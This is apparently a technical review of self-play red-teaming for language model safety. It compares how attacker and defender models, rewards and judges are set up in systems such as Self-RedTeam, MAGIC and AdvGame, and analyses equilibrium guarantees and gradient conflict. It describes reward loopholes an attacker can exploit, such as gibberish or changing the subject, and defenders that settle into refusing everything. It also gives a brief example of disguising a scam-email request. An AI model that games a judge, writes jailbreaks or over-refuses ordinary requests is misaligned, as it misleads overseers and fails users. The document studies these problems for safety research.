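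The argument is sound for this kind of reward, but it applies less well to Self-RedTeam, which Paulus and colleagues cite as the zero-sum alternative. If Self-RedTeam's judge labels a gibberish answer as neither harmful nor a refusal, the harmfulness and refusal parts of the attacker's reward sum to 0 on a harmful prompt, compared with 2 for a harmful answer and −2 for a refusal. The attacker still gets more for gibberish than for a refusal, so some of the problem remains, but it gets more for a real jailbreak than for gibberish. On a harmless prompt, the attacker gets −2 for gibberish, the same as for an ordinary answer.

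MAGIC uses nearly the same scheme as Self-RedTeam. The defender's reward is $R_D = R_{\text{harm}} + R_{\text{ref}}$, where $R_{\text{harm}}$ rewards a safe answer and $R_{\text{ref}}$ rewards refusing only when it should. The attacker receives $-R_D$ plus a term for correct format, which requires it to separate its reasoning from its output. The defender doesn't have to follow this format because Wen and colleagues found that imposing it reduced the defender's general ability.

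MAGIC's reward has a different weakness, the lack of a term for keeping the attacker's rewrite faithful to its seed. The refusal part depends on whether the original seed was harmful, even if the rewrite is not. Suppose each part of the reward is worth 1 point, and the attacker turns a harmful seed into an innocent question. The defender answers properly and gets 1 for a safe answer and −1 for not refusing, so both players score 0. If the defender had refused a real attack, it would have scored 2 and the attacker −2. Changing the subject therefore gains the attacker 2 points without a jailbreak and loses the defender 2 for being helpful. A successful jailbreak still gives the attacker the highest score, and the fine-tuning and a penalty for drift presumably keep most rewrites close to their seeds.

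TriPlay-RL rewards the attacker for keeping the original meaning. It also subtracts a penalty when a new prompt resembles earlier successful ones in wording or meaning, and the penalty grows faster than the resemblance. The attacker is rewarded for fooling several models, including the current defender and Llama and ChatGLM models that are not being trained, so a trick that works only on the defender earns less reward. Using several models is another way to make an attacker less dependent on one opponent, and it would work with shared weights too.

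TriPlay-RL's defender gets −1 for a risky answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful. TriPlay-RL depends heavily on rewarding helpful answers above refusals, because its starting prompts are all harmful and the defender gets no practice with harmless ones. AdvGame similarly prefers deflection to refusal. On harmful prompts, Self-RedTeam instead rewards a refusal more than a safe answer that doesn't refuse.

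### Who learns when

Paulus and colleagues update the attacker and then the defender in every iteration. The order hardly matters, because both updates use text generated before either model changed. A slowly changing average of each model generates this text, mainly to keep training stable. The researchers want to avoid repeatedly training an attacker, collecting its prompts and then training a defender on them, which they consider inefficient and potentially unstable.

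Wen and colleagues alternate on purpose. A training round in MAGIC has two blocks:

1. The attacker is frozen. It writes one attack for each seed, and the defender writes a group of answers to it and learns from their rewards.
2. The defender is frozen. The attacker writes a group of attacks for each seed, the defender answers each one once, and the attacker learns.

The defender sees the attack before it replies, so it should have a best reply to every possible attack, and the attacker should choose its attack with those replies in mind. Wen and colleagues therefore train the defender first and, when they train the attacker, treat that defender as an approximation of one that always gives the best reply. The number of training steps in the first block limits how good this approximation can be.

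Alternation also suits the learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same input. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to one attack earn 2, 2, 2 and −2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so the three good answers each get an advantage of about 0.58 and the bad one gets −1.73. Because all four answered the same attack, the difference in their rewards isn't due to the attack. The attacker's groups are noisier because each attack's reward depends on a single answer, so a weak attack can score well by chance.

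MAGIC's alternation is less rigid than the cycle Paulus and colleagues criticise. While the defender trains, the attacker stops learning but keeps generating new prompts, so the defender isn't memorising a fixed set.

TriPlay-RL also trains one model at a time, in the order attacker, defender, judge, and the defender always faces prompts from the newest attacker. La Malfa and colleagues don't describe training in alternating blocks for Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. They hold the opponent's adapter fixed when they compute each gradient, which is compatible with updating both adapters at every step. In the mosaic system, both roles learn from the same pool of judged conversations. The algorithm selects some by how well the attacker did and others by how well the defender did. In the main Qwen run, it selected two conversations for each role up to step 40, then five for each until the run ended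 at step 65.

### What the judge shares with the players

Giving the attacker and defender separate weights does not determine which model acts as judge. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play uses WildGuard and MAGIC uses Qwen3Guard, both separately trained safety classifiers. Qwen3Guard can also label an answer "controversial", which MAGIC counts as harmful. AdvGame uses one large general-purpose model, with a different instruction for each question it judges. That model is Qwen2.5-32B in the Qwen experiments and an abliterated Llama 3.3 70B in the Llama experiments, so each judge comes from the same family as the models it judges.

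In the mosaic system's Qwen and Gemma experiments, the judge is also a copy of the frozen base model, so the attacker, defender and judge share all their weights except for two small adapters. If the base model fails to recognise some combination of questions as harmful, the judge will probably miss it too, and neither adapter will learn from it. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues tried the same arrangement with a third model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but it judged badly. Conversations drifted off their objective or copied the seed, so the researchers used Qwen as the judge instead.

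The mosaic judge does make one useful distinction that a harmful-or-harmless label would lose. Besides successful attacks and successful defences, it labels some attempts "defanged", meaning that the attacker failed without the defender having stopped it. A zero-sum reward would credit the defender for these. This mirrors the gibberish problem, in which the attacker gets credit for the wrong kind of failure. The judge also scores how far each turn advanced the harmful goal, because you can't tell from a verdict at the end of a conversation which message advanced the goal.

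TriPlay-RL trains its judge along with the attacker and defender. Tan and colleagues collect the attacks and answers from training, then have a panel of other safety models vote on whether each answer is safe and further models assess whether it is useful. The judge learns to reproduce the resulting labels and sets the rewards for both players. A judge that keeps learning from the newest attacks should be harder to exploit than a fixed one, since a trick that fools it can become training data. This only works if the panel labels those answers correctly, because the judge also learns any mistake that most of the panel makes. Updating the judge also makes progress harder to measure, because a defender's average reward can rise between rounds when the defender improves or when the judge becomes more lenient.

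### What each system shares and separates

No system here isolates the effect of separate weights. Paulus and colleagues describe the version of AdvGame that uses numerical scores and GRPO as the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it still differs in two major ways, the separate weights and the swapped reward. They conclude that training a separate attacker is among the choices their ablations showed to be critical. However, the relevant ablation compares an attacker that keeps improving with one that learns only the output format, and both have their own weights. It supports training the attacker but doesn't test the effect of sharing weights. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play comes closest to isolating that effect, though it trains far fewer weights than Self-RedTeam.

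| System | Shared | Separate | Order of updates | Reward | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | Seeds; starting weights in the Qwen runs | Two full models | Both in every iteration | Preferences between pairs, with swapped goals; not zero-sum | Qwen2.5-32B or abliterated Llama 3.3 70B |
| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | Frozen base model; seeds | One adapter per role | Opponent fixed for each gradient; no alternating blocks described | Same as Self-RedTeam | WildGuard |
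| MAGIC | Seeds | Two full models; only the attacker is fine-tuned first | Alternating blocks, defender first | Zero-sum, plus a format term for the attacker | Qwen3Guard |
| TriPlay-RL | Attacks and answers, which also train the judge | Three models, including the judge | Attacker, then defender, then judge | Attacker: success against several models, same meaning, variety; defender: −1, 0 or 1 | The third model, which keeps learning |
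| Mosaic self-play | Frozen base model, usually also the judge's | One adapter per role | Both learn from the same pool of judged conversations | Separate rewards for each role, from a final verdict and scores for each turn | Copy of the frozen base; Qwen for DeepSeek |

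## Does the safety guarantee hold when one model plays both roles?

Besides reporting test results for Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. Benchmarks can't establish this because they contain a limited number of prompts. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of Self-RedTeam's designers, describes the game as "at least pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model". But the proof concerns two players who can each change strategy without changing the other's, while Self-RedTeam trains one model to play both roles.

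### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 applies to a simplified game. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal, and between 0 and 1 for any other safe answer. The attacker gets the opposite. As before, $V$ is the defender's average reward. Liu and colleagues argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at an equilibrium $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ there is some prompt $y^0$ that the defender answers unsafely.
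2. Let the attacker switch to sending $y^0$ every time, while the defender stays the same. The defender now averages −1. At an equilibrium the attacker can't lower the defender's reward by switching, so the defender must have been averaging −1 already.
3. Go back to the original attacker, and let the defender switch to refusing everything. Its average rises from −1 to 0.
4. The defender has gained by changing only its own strategy, which is impossible at an equilibrium. So there is no such prompt.

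In symbols, if $\pi_A^0$ always sends $y^0$ and $\pi_D^0$ always refuses,

$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\le\; V(\pi_A^0, \pi_D^*) = -1 \;<\; 0 = V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^0).$$

The attacker does not need to have sent $y^0$ during training. If $y^0$ worked, an attacker at equilibrium would already be doing at least as well with another prompt.

The proof assumes that refusal always earns zero, which gives the defender a safe option against any attacker. It also assumes that the judge is right, since "safe" here means only that the judge gives a reward of zero or more. Steps 2 and 3 each change one player's strategy while holding the other's fixed. Liu and colleagues themselves note that the theorem describes a property of an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

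The guarantee also has a gap unrelated to weight sharing. The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. Suppose the defender answers a prompt helpfully 80% of the time, earning 0.5, and harmfully the rest of the time, earning −1. Its average reward on this prompt is 0.2, so an attacker that can already hold it to 0 with another prompt has no reason to switch to this one. Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore guarantees safety only on average. This gap disappears for prompts where no answer earns more than a refusal, because any chance of a harmful answer pulls the average below zero.

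For MAGIC, Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe refusal is always available, no best reply can include an unsafe answer. This guarantee is stronger mostly because it assumes more. Wen and colleagues concede that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, and MAGIC's defender trains only on prompts that its attacker writes.

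### When training stops without an equilibrium

With separate weights, a developer can carry out step 2 of the proof by training the attacker to send $y^0$ without changing the defender. In a single model, that training would change the defender too, if only slightly. Step 3 has the same problem, since training a model to refuse everything as defender may also make it refuse to write attacks.

As an extreme example, suppose a model's willingness to write harmful text depends on a single number between 0 and 1, $a$ for the attacker and $d$ for the defender. The attacker's reward is $a + d$, and the defender's is $-(a + d)$. With separate weights, training raises $a$ to 1 and lowers $d$ to 0. Neither player can then gain by changing its number, so this is an equilibrium, and the defender is as safe as it can be.

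If the roles share the number, then $a = d = \theta$. At every value of $\theta$, the attacker's reward pushes it up and the defender's pushes it down by the same amount, so training never changes it. A model that starts at 0.5 stays there, although each role could do better if it could change alone.

More generally, let $g_A$ and $g_D$ be the changes to the weights that would improve each role's own output. Training with separate weights comes to rest only when both are zero. Training with shared weights comes to rest when

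$$g_A + g_D = 0,$$

which also happens when the two are large and opposite. An equilibrium where both are zero is still a resting point, so sharing doesn't remove it, but it can add others that are not equilibria.

The word "equilibrium" sometimes means a Nash equilibrium and sometimes only a point where the attack and defence gradients cancel. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* describes the two rewards as pulling on one set of weights until the model reaches a "sophisticated equilibrium of adversarial creativity and safety robustness". That describes gradients in balance, which need not be a Nash equilibrium. Changing $\lambda$, the weight on the attacker's reward, could distinguish the two cases, because it will upset the balance if the gradients only cancel but make no difference if each role's gradient is zero.

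### Can one model hold two independent strategies?

Unlike the one-number model, a language model can behave differently in its two roles, because its instruction identifies the role. A large enough model could in principle write any attack under one instruction and give any answer under the other. A single set of weights could then contain both strategies in Theorem 1, and the theorem would apply.

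Research on other multi-agent systems offers some support for using one model in both roles. Agents that share a network all learn the same policy if nothing tells them which agent they are, so the usual remedy is to add an indicator of the agent's identity to its input. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves that this allows convergence to optimal policies. The indicator may help less in practice. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a simple identity code only shifts the features in the network's first layer, and that the network still has limited capacity to represent different agents. This limit is probably less severe for Self-RedTeam, because a written instruction to a model with billions of weights is a much richer signal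 than an identity code.

La Malfa and colleagues judge sharing more harshly partly because their analysis leaves out the instructions. It sets the attacker's policy equal to the defender's, $\pi_A = \pi_D = \pi_\theta$, and they state in a footnote that the omission loses no generality. They conclude that a well-posed adversarial game needs distinct policies. The omission matters a good deal here, because one model under two instructions already has distinct policies. Sharing weights affects whether training can find the equilibrium more than whether one exists.

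### Separate weights don't guarantee an equilibrium either

Gradient training can converge to a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium, even when each player has its own variables. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, proved this for zero-sum games in which both players repeatedly take small steps to improve their own results. At such a point, at least one player would gain by changing only its own variables. In a toy game with three local equilibria and one such point, ordinary gradient training could end at any of the four.

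Here is a small game that meets their conditions. The attacker chooses $x$, the defender chooses $y$, and the defender's reward is

$$V(x, y) = x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2.$$

At $x = y = 0$ the defender earns 0, the worst it can do with any choice of $y$ when $x = 0$. It could earn 0.5 by moving to $y = 1$ while the attacker stayed put, so this point is not an equilibrium. But if the defender starts to move up, the attacker responds by making $x$ negative, and soon the defender does better by moving back. With small enough steps, $x$ and $y$ spiral in to zero and stay there.

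Separate variables do have one advantage. Mazumdar and colleagues note that for nearly every local equilibrium in a zero-sum game, training that starts close enough converges to it. The result relies on each player having its own variables, so it doesn't apply to shared weights.

A local equilibrium is also not enough for Theorem 1. It rules out gains only from small changes in strategy, but the proof uses large ones. The attacker replaces all its prompts with $y^0$, and the defender starts refusing everything. A defender could therefore be at a local equilibrium and still fail on a prompt very different from those its attacker writes, whether or not the two share weights.

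Paulus and colleagues show that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium, but only if the players can set the probability of every possible text independently. Real models can't, because each weight affects many texts at once. Harmful answers are also still possible at the equilibrium, because the penalty for drifting from a reference model means the best defender makes that model's bad answers rarer without eliminating them. With their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 1 point below another, its probability relative to the other is about 22,000 times lower than in the reference model.

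### Would a defender that refuses everything count?

Even at a true equilibrium, Theorem 1 guarantees only that the defender is safe, not that it is useful. La Malfa and colleagues show that the defender can even be one that refuses every prompt. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, meaning prompts for which no answer earns more than a refusal. A refusal always earns exactly 0, so no other defender can do better against this attacker than one that always refuses. The attacker can't push that defender's reward below 0 by changing its prompts, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

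An ideal defender, or oracle, is at the other extreme. It refuses malicious prompts and gives the most helpful safe answer to everything else. The attacker's best option against it is again to send only malicious prompts, and the reward is again 0. The two defenders behave identically on every prompt they receive, so the rewards don't favour the helpful one.

This criticism of the theorem is fair because it uses the theorem's own assumption that refusal earns zero on every prompt. But La Malfa and colleagues derive both equilibria before they introduce weight sharing, and the argument applies equally to two separate models, so it doesn't count against sharing weights.

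In Self-RedTeam as Liu and colleagues train it, the defender loses points for refusing a harmless prompt. A defender that always refuses could therefore score higher by answering the harmless prompts, so it isn't at an equilibrium.

These rewards support a stronger conclusion than Theorem 1. With 1 point for each part of the reward and none for format, an ideal defender would earn the maximum of 2 on every prompt, so at an equilibrium the defender must average 2. If it averaged less on some harmful prompt, the attacker could use that prompt for all its harmful seeds and lower the defender's average, and the same goes for harmless prompts. So at any equilibrium, the defender refuses everything the judge labels harmful and properly answers everything the judge labels harmless. Since 2 is the maximum, this holds for every answer the defender might sample.

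Liu and colleagues apply the theorem to their actual rewards differently, by treating the extra reward terms as rules about which strategies are allowed. They say that the theorem then applies unchanged. But their examples include a ban on refusing harmless requests and a requirement that the attacker stay able to write harmless prompts. The strategies in the proof break both rules, since the defender refuses everything and the attacker may send nothing but one harmful prompt. The argument from the maximum reward avoids this problem.

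Two other systems are more exposed to the always-refuse equilibrium. In Safety Self-Play, the method of *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, every goal is harmful and a refusal earns the defender the maximum reward. If the defender always refuses, it can't raise its reward and the attacker can't lower it, so the pair is at an equilibrium.

MAGIC has harmless seeds, but its reward for refusing depends on whether the seed is harmful, even when the attacker changes the subject. Suppose its attacker turns every seed into the same innocent question. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless seeds, the defender averages 1 whether it always answers or always refuses. If it always refuses, no other attack changes that average, so this pair of strategies is also an equilibrium of the zero-sum part of the reward. The attacker's fine-tuning and the drift penalty make this outcome unlikely in practice. The weakness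 appears both in Safety Self-Play, which shares weights, and in MAGIC, which doesn't, so it comes from the rewards.

### What the theorem supports for each arrangement

For two separate models, the theorem describes a possible end point of training, and each player can make the changes that the proof requires. A developer still has to show that training reached that point. The same is nearly true of Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, although its adapters limit how far each role can move from the frozen base model. It keeps Self-RedTeam's rewards, so separating the weights doesn't change which outcomes are equilibria, provided the adapters can represent them.

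The theorem still holds for a single model at any equilibrium its weights can represent, but a plateau in training is weaker evidence that the model has reached one, because the two roles' updates may be cancelling each other out. Liu and colleagues take their defender's nearly 100% rate of harmless answers late in training as a sign that training was moving towards the safe equilibrium, but that rate covers only the attacks the model was writing at the time. Their finished 14-billion-parameter defender still failed on more than a third of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, which a defender at equilibrium would not do unless the judge had mislabelled them.

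A developer can test any of these systems more directly by freezing the defender and continuing to train a copy of the attacker against it. If the attacker's average reward rises, the original pair was not at an equilibrium. If it doesn't rise, that is only modest evidence of an equilibrium, because the attacker may have failed to find a better strategy.

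## Do the two roles' updates work against each other in shared weights?

La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two roles' updates conflict in shared weights, and that this undermines red teaming with a single model. They say the roles drift into agreement, which they call self-consistency: the model writes attacks that it can already resist, so its good results against itself are weak evidence of how it would do against other opponents. Their derivation has a flaw, but a corrected version still describes a possible outcome. How much it matters depends on how far the two roles' gradients overlap, and the one direct measurement so far found a small conflict.

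### The argument for self-consistency

Let $r$ be the defender's reward in the simplified game of Theorem 1, so that the attacker gets $-r$. If the model writes the attack $a$ and then the answer $d$, La Malfa and colleagues give the combined update as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(d \mid a) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big)\big].$$

The first term changes how the model defends and the second how it attacks. They then consider two cases:

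1. The defender resists the attack, so $r$ is positive. The update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid attacks it already handles, and does not discover stronger ones.
2. The attack succeeds, so $r$ is negative. The update makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Both changes apply to the same weights, so La Malfa and colleagues expect them to collide and leave the model mediocre in both roles.

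However, separate weights would give the same signs. Any attacker trained by reinforcement learning becomes less likely to repeat a failed attack, which is how it comes to try others. Sharing weights makes a difference only if changing the probability of one role's text also changes the probability of the other's. Suppose the model, as attacker, disguises a request for a scam email as a training exercise and then, as defender, writes the email. Making that answer less likely might also make the model less willing to bring up scam emails when it attacks, or it might not affect its attacks at all. We can't tell which from the two cases.

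### An inner product that is never positive

To show that the roles are coupled, La Malfa and colleagues take a small step that improves only the defender and work out what it does to the attacker's objective, $J_A$:

$$J_A(\theta + \eta \nabla J_D) \approx J_A(\theta) + \eta\, \nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_D.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $J_D$ is the defender's objective. The dot is an inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in partly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other. La Malfa and colleagues say that when the gradients align, improving the defender also helps the attacker.

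By their own definitions this can't happen. $J_D$ is the average of $r$, and $J_A$ is the average of $-r$ over the same attacks and answers from the same weights. So $J_A = -J_D$ everywhere, and

$$\nabla J_A \cdot \nabla J_D = -\lVert \nabla J_D \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

The equation therefore says only that the defender's gain is the attacker's loss, which is true of any zero-sum game.

The definitions cause a second problem. If $\nabla J_A = -\nabla J_D$, the two gradients add up to zero and the model would never change, yet the combined update above is generally not zero. The results differ because one symbol is used for two kinds of gradient. A full gradient of the defender's score counts the weights' effect through both the answers and the attacks. The combined update, like Self-RedTeam's training, counts only the effect through the answers for the defender and only the effect through the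 attacks for the attacker. The formula for the combined update is therefore right, but the step equation needs these narrower gradients too.

### The argument with role-wise gradients

A role-wise gradient is the update one role asks for when only its own output gets credit for the reward:

$$g_D = \mathbb{E}[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(d \mid a)], \qquad g_A = -\,\mathbb{E}[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)].$$

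The full gradient of the defender's score is $g_D - g_A$, with a minus sign because better attacks lower that score. A step of size $\eta$ along $g_D$ therefore changes the score by about

$$\eta\,(g_D - g_A)\cdot g_D = \eta\,\big(\lVert g_D \rVert^2 - g_A \cdot g_D\big).$$

The first term is real improvement in defence, and the second is a side effect on the attacker. If the gradients oppose each other, $g_A \cdot g_D$ is negative and the score rises faster, partly because the attacker got weaker. If they align, the step also strengthens the attacker, and the score rises more slowly or falls.

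In practice both roles learn, so the full step is along $g_A + g_D$. To separate the effects, we can test each new role against the old version of its opponent. Leaving out the factor $\eta$, the changes are:

| What changes | Shared weights, defender step only | Shared weights, both roles | Separate weights, both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defender's score against the old attacker | $\lVert g_D \rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_D \rVert^2 + g_A \cdot g_D$ | $\lVert g_D \rVert^2$ |
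| New attacker's score against the old defender | $g_A \cdot g_D$ | $\lVert g_A \rVert^2 + g_A \cdot g_D$ | $\lVert g_A \rVert^2$ |
| Defender's score when both are new | $\lVert g_D \rVert^2 - g_A \cdot g_D$ | $\lVert g_D \rVert^2 - \lVert g_A \rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_D \rVert^2 - \lVert g_A \rVert^2$ |

Much of La Malfa and colleagues' concern still holds in this form. When the gradients oppose each other, sharing weights slows both roles by the same amount, and when they are equal and opposite, neither role improves. But aligned gradients would speed both roles up, so the mathematics alone is no reason to expect harm.

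As the bottom row shows, when both roles learn, the overlap cancels out of their score against each other, so to a first approximation the training curve looks the same whether or not the roles interfere. To detect interference, a developer has to keep old checkpoints and test new defenders against old attackers.

### A game with two attacks

Suppose there are only two attacks, X and Y, and the defender can guard against one at a time. The attacker uses X with probability $p$ and otherwise Y. The defender guards against X with probability $q$ and otherwise against Y. The defender succeeds with probability

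$$V = pq + (1-p)(1-q),$$

and the role-wise gradients are $g_D = 2p - 1$ and $g_A = 1 - 2q$. The defender moves towards guarding whichever attack is more common, and the attacker moves away from whichever attack the defender guards more. The only equilibrium is at $p = q = 0.5$, where half of all attacks succeed.

If both roles must use the same number, so that $p = q = \theta$, the gradients add up to $(1 - 2\theta) + (2\theta - 1) = 0$ for every $\theta$, and training leaves the model where it started. At $\theta = 0.9$, the defender stops 82% of the model's own attacks, but an attacker that had no part in the training can succeed 90% of the time by always using Y. The closer $\theta$ is to 0 or 1, the more of its own attacks the model stops and the easier it is for an outside attacker to beat.

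Training only the defender makes this worse. At $\theta = 0.9$ the defender's gradient is 0.8 and the attacker's is −0.8, so a defender-only step of size 0.05 moves $\theta$ to 0.94. The defender's success against itself rises from 82% to 88.7%. Against the old attacker it would have risen only to 85.2%, and the rest of the gain comes from the attacker using X more often. The fresh attacker's success rate also rises, to 94%.

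With separate weights, $p$ and $q$ can move independently, but they don't settle. If both start at 0.7, the attacker shifts towards Y because the defender mostly guards X. The defender still faces more X than Y, so it guards X even more, until $q$ reaches about 0.78 just as $p$ falls to 0.5. After that, Y is the more common attack, so the defender shifts towards guarding Y. With very small steps, the two numbers trace a circle around 0.5, and with larger simultaneous steps they spiral outwards. The convergence result of Mazumdar and colleagues doesn't apply here, because at the equilibrium neither player's score changes when only that player changes its choice.

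A developer who stops training at the wrong moment therefore gets a separate defender that a fresh attacker beats 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a shared model stuck at 0.7. But the separate defender's $q$ averages 0.5 over a full circle, so choosing at random among its past versions gives the equilibrium defence. This doesn't help the stuck model, because its past versions are all the same.

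Suppose instead that the roles share most of their behaviour but each has a small term of its own, so that $p = \theta + \alpha$ and $q = \theta + \delta$. Training changes $\theta$ by $g_A + g_D$, $\alpha$ by $g_A$ and $\delta$ by $g_D$. If both roles start at 0.9, $\theta$ does not change at first, but $\alpha$ falls and $\delta$ rises, so the roles move apart. The updates can now stop only where both gradients are zero, which is the true equilibrium, though $p$ and $q$ still circle it on an oval path. Even small separate terms therefore remove the standstill caused by forcing the roles to be identical, but each role's update still shifts the other through $\theta$.

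A language model playing both roles is closer to this last version, because it gets different instructions and writes different texts in each role. The two roles' gradients need not cancel, or even point in related directions, and the only way to know how much they overlap is to measure it.

### How much the gradients of a real model overlap

La Malfa and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam made models refuse more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, and they attribute this to gradient collisions. Their comparison with separate adapters supports this only for the smallest model. In the main results, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 95.2% of these prompts after training with adapters and 93.2% after Self-RedTeam. At 7 billion parameters the figures were 88.4% and 88.8%, and at 14 billion both were 96.8%. A later breakdown in the paper gives 91.5% and 98.0% for the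 two larger adapter-trained models, without explaining why these differ from the main results. Even a consistent gap would not show that conflicting gradients were the cause, because the paper compares the behaviour of finished models and reports no gradient measurements.

Wen and colleagues call the conflict between the two roles' updates inevitable and illustrate it with a diagram. Their main experiments compare finished models. MAGIC's defenders are mostly safer than Self-RedTeam's in those tests, but the systems differ in too many ways for this to show that the gradients conflict.

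The direct measurement comes from the later work on mosaic attacks by La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues. They ran conversations on 250 harmful goals and 250 harmless prompts with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each conversation they computed the gradient that training would use for each role, on the same weights, and took the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they are unrelated. With the untrained base model in both roles, the averages were:

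| What they compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Both roles in the same conversation, harmful goals | −0.010 |
| Both roles in the same conversation, harmless prompts | −0.007 |
| Attacker in one conversation, defender in another, harmful goals | +0.001 |
| Same conversation, harmful goals, final verdict as the only reward | −0.057 |
| Same conversation, rewards removed | +0.059 |

The two roles' updates do conflict, and the effect is statistically clear but tiny. The cosine between them was negative in 66% of individual conversations, when chance would give 50%. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues calculate that applying both updates to the same weights reduces the squared length of their sum by 0.9%. The conflict was uneven across the network, with a cosine of −0.034 in one group of weights and −0.002 in another.

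The last two rows suggest where the conflict comes from. With the rewards removed, each role becomes more likely to write what it just wrote, and the two gradients point slightly the same way, perhaps because the attack and the answer share a topic. Opposite rewards reverse one of the gradients, which should reverse the sign of the cosine without changing its size. The −0.057 is almost exactly the cosine without rewards, with its sign reversed. The reward used in training also scores each turn's progress towards the harmful goal, which partly decouples the roles and reduces the conflict to −0.010. Self-RedTeam has one attack and one answer per round and no scores for partial progress, so −0.057, though still small, may be the better guide to it.

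These cosines are for single conversations, but a training step sums the gradients from many. In a batch of $N$ conversations, the inner product of the two roles' summed gradients has $N$ terms that pair the roles within a conversation and $N(N-1)$ terms that pair them across conversations. If all the gradients are about equally long, the across-conversation terms outweigh the others once $N$ reaches 12. Taken at face value, the figures for harmful goals then give a slightly positive overlap, meaning that the roles help each other. But the +0.001 comes without a margin of error, and the true value could be zero or slightly negative, so the experiment doesn't settle the sign of the overlap for a whole batch.

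*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), a study of training one language model on several tasks, gives a reason to expect little overlap between updates in a batch. Its analysis assumes that the gradients for different texts share a large common direction and differ by small remainders. Supervised fine-tuning averages the gradients with equal weights, so the common direction remains and different tasks' gradients align. Reinforcement learning weights each text's gradient by its advantage, and the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the common direction cancels, leaving only the remainders. This fits the near-zero figure across conversations. But the analysis concerns separate tasks, while an attacker and a defender have opposite rewards for the same conversation, which produces the negative cosine within a conversation.

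The measurement also covers only one model, which had never trained in both roles, so it describes the start of shared training. The gradients might oppose each other more strongly as the roles specialise. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues repeated the test with their trained adapters playing the two roles, still computing both gradients on the shared base weights, and found a similar or smaller conflict (−0.005 on harmful goals). But those adapters had trained separately, and 200 steps of training on the same weights could give a different result.

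In the Safety Self-Play ablation, one model beat two separate ones in every comparison, which would also be hard to explain if the two roles' updates conflicted severely. The doubts about how that experiment matched the amount of training still apply.

### Parameter sharing in other multi-agent systems

Researchers who train several agents together have studied this trade-off for years, mostly with agents that control players or robots in simulated environments. The proof by Terry and colleagues shows that telling a shared network which agent it is acting for makes optimal policies reachable in principle, but they can be hard to learn in practice. *HyperMARL* (2024) attributes the poor results of shared policies on tasks that need diverse behaviour to gradient interference between agents. It finds that the usual remedy, feeding the agent's identity into the network together with its observations,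 makes the interference worse by tying together the gradients associated with each. Its own method uses a second network to generate each agent's weights from its identity, which lowered the variance of the gradients and let the agents specialise.

Self-RedTeam puts the role instruction and the text to work on in the same prompt, which is the remedy that *HyperMARL* criticises. It is unclear whether the problem carries over to a pretrained language model, because such a model has already learned to behave very differently under different instructions, while the agents in these studies learn what their identity signal means during training.

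Another approach is to share weights only among agents with similar jobs. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) trains models to predict each agent's next observation and reward from what that agent sees and does, then uses them to group similar agents, with one shared policy per group. This method would probably put an attacker and a defender in different groups, because the same conversation gives them opposite rewards.

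*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with language models. The researchers trained models to solve mathematics and coding problems as teams. In one arrangement, three voters propose answers and an aggregator picks or combines them. The researchers froze Qwen3 models of three sizes and trained either one adapter shared by all roles or a separate one for each type of role. Separate adapters learned faster in nearly every matched pair and usually reached a higher peak. For the voting team on mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked at 50.9% with separate adapters and 46.5% with a shared one.

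Zeng and colleagues traced much of this apparent interference to how their training averages loss. It averages each output's loss over its own words, so a short output counts as much as a long one. The aggregator wrote much shorter texts than the voters, and its gradient made up far more than its share of the shared update. When they scaled each role's loss by its average output length, the shared adapter learned almost as fast as the separate ones, and its peak matched theirs to within noise. They trained each setting only once, and their roles cooperate, so the result may not transfer directly to an attacker and defender.

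Red teaming could easily have the same imbalance. A refusal is often a single line, while a disguised request may take a paragraph. If a system averages losses in this way, the defender's share of the update could grow as it learns to refuse, and the attacker would learn more slowly even if the two gradients didn't conflict. Before blaming a weak attacker on shared weights, researchers should check how much of the update each role receives.

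### The dependence that separate weights leave in place

Separate weights remove the interference, so the term $g_A \cdot g_D$ disappears from the table above. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues also report a cosine of about −0.0001 between the two adapters' gradients, but this is not further evidence, because the two gradients are for different weights. They acknowledge that the interference is zero by construction.

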